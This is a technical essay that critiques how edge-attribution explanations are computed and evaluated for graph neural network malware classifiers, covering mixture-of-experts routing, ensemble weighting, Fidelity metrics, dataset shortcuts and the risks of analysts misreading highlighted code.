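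This check would take little work to run on malware classifiers. Researchers could keep the GCN's three layers, replace their weights with random ones, and rerun the gradient methods on the same programs. For an average benign program, the Jaccard index between the old and new top 5% of edges should be close to the 0.03 expected by chance. If it were much higher, comparison with the degree-based baseline would help show whether the graph's layout was responsible.

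## Can edge scores from several experts be combined into one faithful explanation?

Some malware classifiers combine several networks, or several readouts of one network, and each part can rank a program's edges differently. An analyst needs a single ranking, which can be made by adding up the parts' edge scores, with more weight on the parts that contributed more to the prediction. Whether this ranking is faithful depends on how the classifier combines its parts.

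### Six experts and a router

In a mixture of experts, several predictors called experts process the same input, and a small network called the router sets how much each one counts for that input. The 2026 malware classifier of Shokouhinejad and colleagues has six experts. They share three message-passing layers and differ in how they pool the block vectors into one vector for the graph:

| Statistic | All blocks count equally | Blocks count in proportion to their degree |
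|---|---|---|
| Mean | E1 | E4 |
| Standard deviation | E2 | E5 |
| Maximum | E3 | E6 |

For E4 to E6, a block with 12 neighbours counts six times as much as one with two. The message-passing layers use the same six combinations to pool each block's neighbours. The printed formula for the standard deviation must contain a mistake, because it squares the weights along with the values. Under that formula, two equally weighted blocks that both have the value 1 would get a variance of −0.5 instead of 0.

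The router receives all six graph vectors, joined into one long vector $H_G$, and computes a probability for each expert:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\phi(W_2 H_G)\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. The router keeps the two experts with the highest probabilities, a set called $T$ here, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The classifier's score is the weighted sum of the experts' scores:

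$$g_e = \frac{p_e}{\sum_{i \in T} p_i} \;\text{ for } e \in T, \qquad g_e = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}, \qquad F = \sum_{e=1}^{6} g_e\, o_e$$

Here $o_e$ is expert $e$'s score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so a positive $F$ means "malicious". If the two highest probabilities are 0.42 and 0.18, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

A router can select the same few experts for every file. To discourage this, the training loss includes a load-balancing penalty, $\sum_e q_e \log(6 q_e)$, where $q_e$ is expert $e$'s average weight over a batch of files. The penalty is 0 if all six averages are equal and 1.79 if one expert gets all the weight. The router selected E4 and E6 for most test files when trained without the penalty, and its selections were much more varied when the penalty was included.

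The router's weights do not show which code mattered, because all six experts pool the same blocks. *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (2018) describes a design that gives each expert a single input feature, so an expert's weight also measures the importance of its feature. A similar malware classifier would need a separate expert for each region of a program.

### Adding up the edge scores

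To explain a prediction, Shokouhinejad and colleagues run an explainer on each of the two selected experts and add up the scores, using the router's weights:

$$A_j = \sum_{e \in T} g_e\, a_{e,j}$$

Here $a_{e,j}$ is the score of edge $j$ for expert $e$, and $A_j$ is the edge's final score. If an edge scores 0.5 for the expert with weight 0.7 and 0.1 for the expert with weight 0.3, its final score is 0.38.

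If the weights were fixed, this sum would be exact for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients as the edges rise from zero to full strength. Sundararajan and colleagues list linearity among the method's properties, meaning that if one network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Linearity applies to the scores before the softmax. Suppose two experts with equal weights have scores of 4 and −1. The classifier's score is 1.5, which the softmax turns into a malware probability of 0.82. The experts' own probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63. Adding up explanations of the experts' probabilities would therefore explain 0.63 rather than the classifier's output of 0.82. Shokouhinejad and colleagues do not specify whether they explained scores or probabilities.

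They also suggest that other explainers could supply the edge scores, but the sum is not exact for all of them. Saliency, for example, ignores the sign of each slope. If an edge has a slope of 0.5 for one expert and −0.5 for the other, and the two experts have equal weights, the effects cancel in the classifier, but the weighted sum of the saliency scores is still 0.5.

### The missing router term

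In the actual classifier the weights are not fixed, because the router computes them from the graph. Weakening an edge can change the experts' scores, their weights or both. By the product rule, the slope of the classifier's score with respect to the edge's multiplier $m_j$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_j} = \sum_{e \in T} g_e \frac{\partial o_e}{\partial m_j} \;+\; \sum_{e \in T} o_e \frac{\partial g_e}{\partial m_j}$$

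The published explanation leaves out the second part, the edge's effect through the router.

Suppose two experts' scores are 2 and −1, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The classifier's score is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 1.1$, so the label is "malicious". Removing a certain edge leaves both experts' scores unchanged but shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The classifier's score falls to $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4$, and the label becomes "benign". If the edge has no effect on either expert at any strength, both experts give it an edge score of 0. Its final edge score is then also 0, the same as for an edge that has no effect on the classifier, even though removing it changes the label.

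Such an edge could exist because the router uses all six graph vectors, including those of the four experts it does not select. Suppose it selects E3 and E6, which use maxima. Weakening an edge might change only blocks whose values are below those maxima, so both experts' scores would stay the same. The averages used by E1 and E4 would still change, which can shift the weights.

Because the two weights add up to 1, the missing part simplifies to

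$$(o_1 - o_2)\,\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial m_j}$$

so it is large only when the experts' scores are far apart. As long as the same two experts remain selected, a shift in the weights can change the label only if one score is positive and the other negative. With scores of 2 and 0.5, every possible weighting gives "malicious". The omission should therefore matter most for files on which the experts disagree, and analysts may well need an explanation most for those files.

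Researchers can use completeness to check how much the sum misses in total. Let $F(1)$ be the classifier's score on the intact graph and $F(0)$ its score with every edge at zero. If the experts' own Integrated Gradients scores are exact, the shortfall is

$$F(1) - F(0) - \sum_j A_j = \sum_e \big(g_e(1) - g_e(0)\big)\, o_e(0)$$

where $g_e(1)$ is expert $e$'s weight on the intact graph, and $g_e(0)$ and $o_e(0)$ are its weight and score with every edge at zero. Computing this takes only one extra run of the classifier. If the edge in the example were the program's only edge, the shortfall would be $0.5 \times 2 + (-0.5) \times (-1) = 1.5$, the full drop from 1.1 to −0.4. A shortfall of zero would not prove the ranking correct, since errors on different edges can cancel.

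### Treating the weights as constants on purpose

Leaving out a term like this can be deliberate. Transformers combine input vectors using attention weights that depend on the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated those weights as constants when computing explanations. They proved that the simpler method they started from, which multiplies each input by its slope, can produce scores that don't add up to the output, partly because the attention weights and the inputs vary together. Holding the weights constant fixed this, and the resulting explanations did better than existing methods in most of their perturbation tests, including tests on graphs.

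Another option is to give the weights some of the credit. AttnLRP, a later method for transformers, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. In the malware example, the router would get 0.55 of the 1.1 score, to be divided among the edges that influenced it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttnLRP's developers found it outperformed the method of Ali and colleagues. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) lists two more rules. One divides the credit in proportion to the factors' signed values, and the other uses their absolute values.

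None of these experiments involved a malware router, but they show that treating weights as constants can produce a useful ranking. The ranking shows only which edges mattered given the router's weights, not which edges led to those weights.

### When the selected experts change

Differentiating through the router would capture its gradual effects on the weights, but not the effect of replacing one expert with another. Suppose the top expert has a router probability of 0.4 and a score of 1, and two other experts are almost tied at 0.2, with scores of 2 and −3. If the router selects the expert with a score of 2, the classifier's score is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 1.33$. A tiny change to the graph could put the other expert ahead and lower the score to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = -0.33$, and the slope just before the switch would not reflect this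 drop.

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that the scores add up to the change in output covers only functions without such jumps. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures what happens when this condition fails, using Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model. In one setting, the router chose the experts again at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. In the other, it kept the experts chosen for the real input, and only their weights could vary. The table gives the median share of the output change, over 60 questions, that the scores did not account for.

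| Points on the path | Experts chosen again | Experts kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Fixing the experts reduced the error for 57 of the 60 questions at 200 points, which suggests that switching caused much of it. But the scores for words and word fragments, which correspond to edge scores, were still useful when the router chose again. They beat random rankings for 91% of the model's outputs in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the error was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, so a large shortfall on malware would be a reason to test the ranking rather than reject it outright.

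Researchers could also explain the router's choice separately. *RouterInterp* (2026) does this for language models with a routing margin, which is an expert's router score minus the score it must exceed to be selected. When the router selects two experts, the score to exceed is the second-highest among the other experts. If the three highest scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1, the second expert has a margin of 0.1. Ranking edges by the slope of this margin with respect to each edge's multiplier would show which edges kept that expert selected, including edges that the weighted sum misses.

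### Putting the experts on a common scale

Shokouhinejad and colleagues mention that the experts' edge scores can be normalised before they are summed, but do not say whether they did this in their experiments. Normalising can change which edge ranks highest. Suppose the expert with weight 0.7 gives edge A a score of 0.1, the expert with weight 0.3 gives edge B a score of 4, and all other scores are 0. Without normalisation, A gets 0.07 and B gets 1.2. If each expert's scores are first divided by their total, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

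The unnormalised ranking is correct for fixed weights, because edge B changes the classifier's score more. Normalising makes sense for an explainer whose scale is arbitrary, but it discards information from Integrated Gradients, whose scores are already in the units of the classifier's output.

### What the experiments found

The best mixture labelled 93.59% of the test files correctly, compared with 89.10% for the best single models that Shokouhinejad and colleagues trained on the same data. The published percentages fit a test set of 156 files, 59 benign and 97 malicious, so each file accounts for 0.64 percentage points. A 20% share of the study's 831 programs would be 166 files, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

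| How the classifier combines its experts | Accuracy | Correct files, out of 156 | Is the weighted sum exact for Integrated Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all six | 92.31% | 144 | Yes |
| Varying weights for all six | 89.10% | 139 | No, it misses shifts in the weights |
| One selected expert | 91.03% | 142 | Only while the same expert is selected |
| Two selected experts, no load balancing | 91.67% | 143 | No, it misses shifts and switches |
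| Two selected experts, with load balancing | 93.59% | 146 | No, it misses shifts and switches |

The last column assumes that the explainer uses the scores before the softmax without normalising them. The paper states that every mixture beat the single models, but the mixture with varying weights for all six experts only tied with the best single model.

The best mixture classified seven more files correctly than the best single models, but only two more than equal weighting. Its accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Replacing the router with equal weighting would therefore have lowered accuracy only slightly in this test, and it would have removed the router term.

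The researchers then explained the five mixtures with Integrated Gradients and kept or removed between 5% and 95% of the edges. The mixture with two selected experts and load balancing had the best combination of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and it had the highest characterization score at every size. The same design without load balancing came second. These results appear only as curves.

### A better curve can come from a different model

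Shokouhinejad and colleagues conclude that routing-aware explanations are more necessary and sufficient than those from equal or varying weights for all six experts. But each curve comes from a separately trained classifier, so the experiment changes the model as well as the explanation. The equal-weight mixture scored worse than the two-expert mixtures, even though their explanations omit a router term and its explanation has none to omit. This is most likely because the classifiers respond differently when edges are missing.

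Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how large such differences can be. They studied scores that average the drop in a model's output as a test removes features one after another, starting with the top-ranked. Two of their invented models simply add up four features, each of which is 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

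The correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the features in the correct order gives an average drop of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

Real language models differed too. On one set of short reviews, the highest average drop that any ranking could achieve was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by where it falls between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of explainers tested on the same model.

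They did not test measures based on changed labels, such as the Fidelity scores used here, but they suspect these measures have the same flaw. A label changes sooner if the model depends on fewer features. If the two-expert mixture relies on a few edges and the equal-weight mixture relies on many, the two-expert mixture could get better Fidelity scores even if both explanations were perfect.

Their correction is impractical for whole CFGs. Its faster version needs about $B N^2$ runs of the model for an input with $N$ features, where $B$ is at least 5 in most of their experiments. For a program with 15,200 edges, that is over a billion runs. Comparing explanations of the same trained classifier avoids the problem with far less computation.

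### The stacked ensemble

An earlier malware classifier from the same group combines three complete GNNs instead of six readouts. In August 2025, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, trained a GCN, a GIN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A further network, the meta-learner, then combines their predictions. It gives each GNN's pair of class probabilities $y_i$ an attention weight $w_i$ and feeds the weighted pairs into several more layers:

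$$F = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,w_1 y_1;\; w_2 y_2;\; w_3 y_3\,]\big)$$

The explanation uses the attention weights to combine the three GNNs' normalised edge scores:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, \frac{a_{i,j}}{\sum_{l} a_{i,l}}$$

This sum is less justified than the one for the mixture, because it is not exact even if the attention weights are fixed. The later layers can amplify, reverse or cancel any of their inputs. For example, the GIN could have an attention weight of 0.6 while the next layer multiplies its probabilities by zero. The explanation would then consist mainly of edges from the GIN, even though the GIN did not affect the result.

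The normalisation can also reverse a ranking if the scores keep their signs, as Integrated Gradients scores normally do. For example, if two edges have scores of 1 and −3, their total is −2. Dividing each score by that total gives −0.5 and 1.5, so the edge that lowered the GNN's score now ranks first.

The ensemble labelled 86.14% of the test files correctly, compared with 83.73% for the best single GNN. Those percentages are consistent with 143 and 139 of 166 files, a difference of four. The researchers tested explanations from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation for both the ensemble and the single models, which the mixture study left out. The ensemble had a lower (better) Fidelity- than the single GNNs and a similar Fidelity+.

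The lower Fidelity- may reflect a classifier that is less sensitive to changes in the graph. When the researchers added up to 30% fake edges to the test graphs, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the single GNNs' accuracy fell by 3.3 to 4.5. A classifier that assigns the same labels after the graph changes will tend to have a low Fidelity- whichever edges the explanation keeps. This is only a possible reason for the lower score, since adding edges differs from removing them, but the published comparison does not rule it out.

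### The missing comparison

Neither study compares the weighted sum with an unweighted one on the same trained classifier, so neither shows that the weights improve the explanation. To find out, researchers could keep one trained two-expert mixture fixed and test several rankings on the same files, with the same numbers of edges:

| Ranking | What a comparison with the published sum would show |
|---|---|
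| Unweighted sum of the two selected experts' scores | Whether the router's weights improve the ranking |
| Scores from the expert with the larger weight | Whether the second expert adds anything |
| Integrated Gradients on the whole mixture, with the two selected experts fixed | Whether shifts in the weights matter |
| Integrated Gradients on the whole mixture, with the router free to switch experts | Whether allowing switches helps or harms the ranking |
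| Random edges | Whether the published sum beats chance |

Integrated Gradients is no harder to run on the whole mixture than on the experts, since one edge mask can apply to all of them at once. It would also work on the stacked ensemble, whose meta-learner has no abrupt switches, and would include the effect of the later layers that the attention weights leave out.

With 156 test files, a difference of three percentage points in Fidelity+ would come from only about five files, so researchers should also count the files on which two rankings give different results. Repeating the test on several trained mixtures would show whether the difference is more than chance.

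The same experiment could measure how often the router alone changes a label. After each removal, researchers would combine the new weights with the experts' original scores. In the earlier example, this gives −0.4, so the shift in weights alone changes the label. Combining the original weights with the new scores gives 1.1, so the experts' scores did not contribute. If the router alone rarely changes a label, leaving it out of the published sum makes little difference.

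## When does an explanation mislead a malware analyst?

An unfaithful explanation can mislead an analyst by highlighting code that looks malicious although the classifier did not use it. Fidelity tests can expose some of these explanations. An analyst may also draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation, for example by mistaking harmless compiler code for an attack. Fidelity tests do not detect this error because they do not measure what analysts conclude.

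### Code that looks malicious

Herath and colleagues examined CFGExplainer's output by hand. They took 11 to 15 samples from each of their eleven malware families and read the 20% of blocks that CFGExplainer ranked highest. Most of their published examples show one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Families with a published example | What the researchers suspected | Where ordinary programs have it |
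|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction changes the register EAX right after a function call | 9 of 11 | Tampering with the function's return value | Compilers reuse EAX constantly |
| An XOR with a constant or another value | 6 of 11 | Encrypting or decrypting hidden code | Checksums, hashing and legitimate encryption |
| Instructions that do nothing | 2 of 11 | Delaying or disguising the program | Padding that compilers add to align code |

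Functions in these programs normally leave their result in the EAX register, so a change to EAX can look suspicious. In the example from the Bifrose family, the program calls `Sleep`, a Windows function that pauses it, and then overwrites EAX. But `Sleep` returns no value, so there is no result to tamper with, and the program is probably reusing a free register.

The Swizzor example begins with a call to a function labelled "SEH prolog", the name of a helper that Microsoft's C++ compiler inserts to set up error handling. Many harmless programs contain it. The classifier recognised Swizzor from the top 20% of blocks 96% of the time. Compiler code may have contributed to that, but one example can't show whether it did.

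Other examples are more convincing. The do-nothing instructions in Vundo sit between instructions that save registers, an odd place for compiler padding. Lmir XORs a byte with a table entry, as a simple decryption routine would. Herath and colleagues also acknowledge that do-nothing instructions appear in benign programs.

In the highlighted code from Ldpinch, a password-stealing malware family, the Windows function calls show one thread reading data from a pipe and sending it over the network, while another receives data and writes it to a pipe. This behaviour is consistent with a backdoor, but a legitimate remote-administration tool could make the same calls. Given only the top 20% of blocks, the classifier correctly labelled 64% of Ldpinch samples, so the highlighted code was not enough to identify the rest.

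The classifier's task was to tell eleven malware families apart, so a pattern that appears in nine of them does little to explain why it chose a particular one.

### What the classifier received

These readings are more doubtful because the classifier's input, 12 counts for each block, leaves out the order of the instructions, the registers they use and the names of the functions they call.

The classifier therefore could not detect that an instruction changed EAX immediately after a call. It could not distinguish a useful move from `mov eax, eax`, which does nothing, or a call that creates a pipe from one that draws a window. If the software counts XOR and addition together as arithmetic, replacing every XOR with an addition would change neither the classifier's input nor the label it assigns.

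CFGExplainer may still have ranked the right blocks. A block of six do-nothing instructions is unusual because it has several instructions but no calls or moves, and the classifier could have responded to that. The ranking would then be faithful, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the classifier had recognised an obfuscation trick.

### A comparison that would settle it

Herath and colleagues did not compare the top-ranked blocks with the rest of the same program or with benign files. Without that comparison, finding a suspicious pattern in those blocks is weak evidence. For example, if 10 of a program's 1,000 blocks contain a pattern, a random 20% of the blocks would include at least one of those 10 about 89% of the time.

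To settle the question, researchers could count each pattern in three places. These invented results show how they might read the counts:

| Top-ranked blocks | Other blocks in the malware | Blocks in benign programs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The pattern is ordinary, and the explainer does not favour it |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | The pattern is typical of malware, but the explainer does not favour it |
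| 30% | 5% | 5% | The explainer favours a pattern that is rare elsewhere |

The comparison should use blocks of similar length, because a long block is more likely to contain any given pattern. The people counting should not know which blocks the explainer selected. Even the result in the bottom row would only describe which blocks the explainer tends to select. Researchers would have to alter the pattern in the program and classify the program again to find out whether the classifier relied on it.

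Malicious files contain a lot of harmless code, and Saqib, Fung and colleagues argue in *GAGE*, which presents a graph explainer for malware, that this code can mislead gradient methods into highlighting it. Their objection holds only if the classifier ignored the harmless code. If the classifier used it, a faithful explainer has to highlight it, and an explanation that showed only malicious code would be convincing but wrong.

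GAGE, too, selects subgraphs without directly checking whether their code is malicious. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate subgraphs and keeps the best, to find one that is sufficient, meaning that its predicted probabilities are close to those of the complete graph.

### Faithful explanations of a shortcut

A classifier can learn a shortcut, which is a feature that separates the classes in its training data without having much to do with malware. The 2026 mixture-of-experts study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues took its benign files from one collection and its malware from two others, and the graphs differ a great deal between them:

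| Collection | Label | Files | Average blocks | Average edges | Average edges divided by average blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DikeDataset | Benign | 319 | 9,059 | 15,171 | 1.67 |
| PMML | Malware | 390 | 14,247 | 23,978 | 1.68 |
| BODMAS | Malware | 122 | 63,226 | 66,034 | 1.04 |

The BODMAS graphs are on average seven times as large as the benign ones and much sparser, so a classifier might recognise many of them by their layout alone. This would work less well for PMML, whose graphs are more like the benign ones.

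The group's GCN was 94.74% accurate in the 2025 consistency study, where BODMAS supplied 52% of the malware, and the same kind of GCN was 86.54% accurate in the 2026 study, where BODMAS supplied 24%. A layout shortcut could explain part of this difference. But the 2025 study also had three times as many programs, and labeling every file malicious would have been 81% accurate, compared with 62% in 2026.

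Researchers could get better evidence by reporting the accuracy for each malware collection separately and by training a classifier on only the number of blocks and edges. If this classifier came close to the GNN's accuracy, the GNN's result would be little evidence that it had learned anything about malicious code.

A classifier may also use the compiler, the program's age or the packer as a shortcut. Suppose most of the malware in a training set is packed and most of the benign programs are not, so the classifier learns to recognise unpacking code. If it then flags a harmless packed program, a faithful explanation highlights the unpacking loop, which the analyst might reasonably mistake for a step in an attack.

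An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert. If a classifier flags malware because of a compiler's start-up code, as in the earlier example, the analyst may recognise the highlighted code as harmless and conclude that the program is too. The explanation was faithful in both cases, but the analyst assumed that it showed what was malicious about the program.

Herath and colleagues point out that different classifiers may rely on different blocks for the same prediction. An explanation therefore describes one classifier's behaviour, and the malicious code may be elsewhere in the program.

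Higgins and colleagues suggest that explanations can help confirm that a prediction does not rest on a spurious feature. A single explanation is unlikely to do this, because start-up code looks unremarkable in one program. Researchers would have a better chance if they collected the top-ranked blocks from hundreds of files, looked for code that recurs, and checked whether it also appears in benign programs from other sources.

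That last check needs more varied data. In the study by Higgins and colleagues, for example, all the benign files and none of the malware come from DikeDataset. Researchers could train on PMML malware and test on BODMAS malware, but they would also need a second source of benign programs. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their method generalises and that more datasets of Windows programs are needed to find out.

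### False alarms come with explanations too

An explainer ranks the edges of any graph it receives, so false alarms come with highlighted code just as correct alerts do. The best mixture in the 2026 study missed 2 of 97 malicious test files and wrongly flagged 8 of 59 benign ones. If 1% of the files reaching a company were malware, those rates would give about 98 correct alerts and 1,340 false ones for every 10,000 files.

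About 93% of the alerts would then be false. The false-alarm rate comes from only 59 benign test files, so the real rate could be considerably higher or lower, but false alerts remain a problem wherever malware is rare. An analyst who starts by asking how the highlighted code harms the computer has already assumed that the file is malware, which in this example is usually wrong.

### How much an analyst has to read

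Explanations can also be too long to use. For an average BODMAS program, an explanation that keeps 5% of the edges has 3,300 of them, which can join up to 3,301 blocks if they form one connected subgraph. At ten seconds per block, an analyst would need about nine hours to read that many blocks. The same share of an average benign program would take about two hours.

An analyst who has time to read only 50 blocks would see less than 0.1% of an average BODMAS program. But the smallest explanations in the consistency study contain 5% of the edges, and Higgins and colleagues used 10% of the blocks. The published Fidelity scores therefore apply to explanations much larger than this analyst could read, and the top 50 blocks might score far worse. Researchers should also test small, fixed numbers of blocks, such as 20, 50 and 100.

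An analyst with thousands of blocks to check will probably skim for something suspicious, such as a call that deletes files. Edge scores don't show which instruction mattered, so the analyst can easily pick the wrong one. If a highlighted block contains eight instructions, the analyst may choose the one that best fits the label, even if the classifier reacted to the other seven.

Pictures can make an explanation look easier to interpret than it is. The consistency study shows the top 5% of one program's edges as coloured regions of a graph but does not describe what the code in them does. Higgins and colleagues illustrate their method on a malware graph after removing 99.9% of its nodes to make the picture readable. They describe explainability at the strongest coarsening as extremely poor.

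### Edges that may never run

The analyst also depends on the accuracy of the control flow graph. In *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) write that they execute each program in a controlled environment to obtain its graph. This description could easily mislead a reader, because the graphs come from angr's emulation and an edge does not necessarily record something the program did. A highlighted edge might lead to code that runs only after a certain date, and the program may never have reached that code on the victim's computer.

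The graph can also contain wrong edges. If the analysis tool gives an indirect jump too many destinations, some edges represent transfers that can't happen. The classifier still passes messages along those edges, so a high score on one of them can be faithful to the classifier, but an analyst who follows it will be studying a sequence of actions that the program can't perform.

An explanation can also mislead an analyst when the graph is missing code. If the emulator fails to get past the unpacking routine, the graph contains that routine but not the program it unpacks. The explanation can then highlight only the unpacking code, and the analyst might conclude that the sample does nothing else.

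Neither Higgins and colleagues nor Shokouhinejad and colleagues report how many edges angr missed or added, so it is hard to say how common these errors are. Before relying on a highlighted edge, an analyst can run the program in an isolated environment with a debugger to see whether control passes along that edge. Not seeing the transfer doesn't rule it out, because malware may wait for a date or a command before taking that path.

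### Benign verdicts and missed malware

A "benign" label is harder to explain than a "malicious" one. A few blocks can be enough to show that a program is malicious, but showing that it is harmless requires checking all of it. Edge scores can highlight only code that is present, so they can't highlight the absence of an encryption loop.

Suppose an attacker adds a small password stealer to a legitimate installer, and the classifier labels the result benign because most of the code resembles benign software. A faithful explanation highlights the installer's ordinary code. The analyst reads that code, finds nothing wrong and closes the case, even though the explanation left out the password stealer.

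In the tests by Higgins and colleagues, explanations of benign programs scored higher than those of malware, but this should not reassure an analyst. The characterization score of 0.805 for benign programs requires a Fidelity+ of at least 0.67, which means that removing the explanation made the classifier label at least two thirds of these programs malicious, although nobody had added malicious code.

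One possible reason is that the classifier labels a program malicious when it doesn't find enough familiar harmless code. If so, malware that includes a copy of such code might pass as benign. Another is that the classifier reacted to the damage caused by removing part of the graph. The published scores do not distinguish between the two.

Researchers have paid the least attention to explaining missed malware. The classifier that Higgins and colleagues trained on complete CFGs missed about 10 of 78 malicious test files, and their explanation scores exclude those files. Shokouhinejad and colleagues' matching method explains only files that the classifier has labelled malicious, so an analyst would get no explanation for a missed file.

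Integrated Gradients could help here if the software keeps the signs of its scores. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so an edge that raises the probability of "benign" lowers the probability of "malicious" by the same amount. When the classifier labels a file benign, the edges with the most negative scores pushed it most strongly towards "malicious". Those edges are a good place to start for an analyst who suspects a missed infection. Saliency can't identify these edges because it discards the signs.

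### Highlighting single instructions

The instruction-level graphs of Higgins and colleagues can reduce how much code an analyst has to read. For a PMML program of average size, the block-level explanation contains about 1,420 blocks. If each block has five instructions, that is about 7,100 instructions, of which the instruction-level explanation keeps about 710.

The result is still easy to misread because the instruction-level classifier receives only part of each opcode, without the registers or constants. `xor eax, eax` is a routine way to set a register to zero and `xor eax, ecx` might be a step in decryption, but both have the same opcode. An analyst who finds the second one highlighted will naturally take into account the registers, which the classifier never received.

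This classifier did not raise the alert, so the analyst also has little reason to think that the alert depended on the instructions in the shorter list.

### Matching code against earlier explanations

Shokouhinejad and colleagues try to give the highlighted code a meaning by comparing it with code from earlier files. Their method, SubMatch, works as follows:

1. Train a GNN on benign and malicious programs, and run an explainer on the training files that it labels correctly.
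2. Use GEC to extract a connected explanation subgraph from each of these files.
3. Classify each subgraph on its own. If it keeps the label of its file, store it as a "verified" benign or malicious subgraph.
4. When the GNN labels a new file malicious, search the file's graph for copies of the stored subgraphs.
5. Give each block one point for every malicious subgraph it matches. If it matches only benign subgraphs, subtract one point for each. A block with no match gets 0.

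The word "verified" could easily mislead an analyst. It means the GNN repeated its own label, which tests sufficiency. The method does not require a person to check that the code is malicious. If the GNN has learned to recognise a compiler common in the malware collection, that compiler's start-up code can enter the library as a verified malicious subgraph, and SubMatch will then flag it in other programs.

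The scoring rule makes this worse. A block that matches one malicious subgraph and nine benign ones gets a score of +1, because any malicious match overrides the benign ones. Shokouhinejad and colleagues chose this rule to be cautious, but it hides the nine benign matches, which are the best evidence that the block is ordinary code. An analyst would find it more useful to see both counts.

A block can also score high just because it is common in the training data. If that data contains 20 nearly identical samples from one malware family, a block they share can score 20, while a more dangerous routine from a rarer family scores 1.

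The researchers used 115 malicious and 320 benign programs, with 23 of the malicious ones in the test set. They first required the matched blocks to have the same connections and the same vectors. With Integrated Gradients as the explainer, the results depended on the type of GNN:

| GNN | Malicious test files with a match | Malicious test files without one |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16 | 7 |
| GraphSAGE | 15 | 8 |
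| GAT | 12 | 11 |

Even with the GCN, 7 of the 23 malicious files had no match. Some of them may never have reached the matching step because the GNN had labelled them benign. If a file reaches that step and has no match, all its blocks score 0, which Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe as neutral. An analyst should read 0 as "unknown", since a new kind of malware would also score 0.

None of the malicious files matched a benign subgraph in this test, which the researchers take as a sign that the matches are meaningful. But unrelated programs often share library code, so some overlap would be normal, and finding none may just mean that the matching was too strict. The block vectors encode constants and memory offsets, so the same routine can get a different vector when a program stores its data at a different address. Exact matching would then miss the routine, as a traditional signature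 can.

The researchers also tried a looser version that treated two blocks as equivalent if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Some blocks then matched both benign and malicious subgraphs. They demonstrate this version on one malicious file but do not report how often it found a match across the test set.

The most important missing test is whether the "malicious" subgraphs also appear in benign programs. Shokouhinejad and colleagues report matches only for malicious test files, although a fifth of their benign programs, about 64 files, should have been available for comparison. A stored subgraph that appeared in half of those benign files would be useless as a sign of malware.

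SubMatch could still help an analyst find related samples quickly, especially if a person had reviewed and named each stored subgraph. But its scores count similarities to earlier explanations. They do not measure how much a block influenced the GNN's decision about the new file, so a match is not evidence that the GNN used the matching code.

### Evidence from analysts

Neither Shokouhinejad and colleagues nor Higgins and colleagues report an experiment in which analysts used the explanations, so both groups assume that the explanations help analysts. The manual analysis by Herath and colleagues comes closest to such an experiment, but they examined the output of their own explainer on samples they had chosen by family.

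A useful experiment would ask working analysts to judge the same kinds of files under different conditions, with a separate group for each:

| What the analysts receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The label alone | How well they do without an explanation |
| The label and the explainer's top blocks | Whether the explanation improves their decisions or saves time |
| The label and random connected blocks of the same number | Whether any highlighted code would have the same effect |
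| A faithful explanation of a classifier with a known shortcut | Whether they notice that the classifier relied on something irrelevant |

The researchers should record how often the analysts are right, how long they take and how confident they are. Asking analysts whether an explanation seems helpful would mostly measure its plausibility. The files should include false alarms and missed malware, because an analyst who trusts the classifier will always be right about files it labels correctly.
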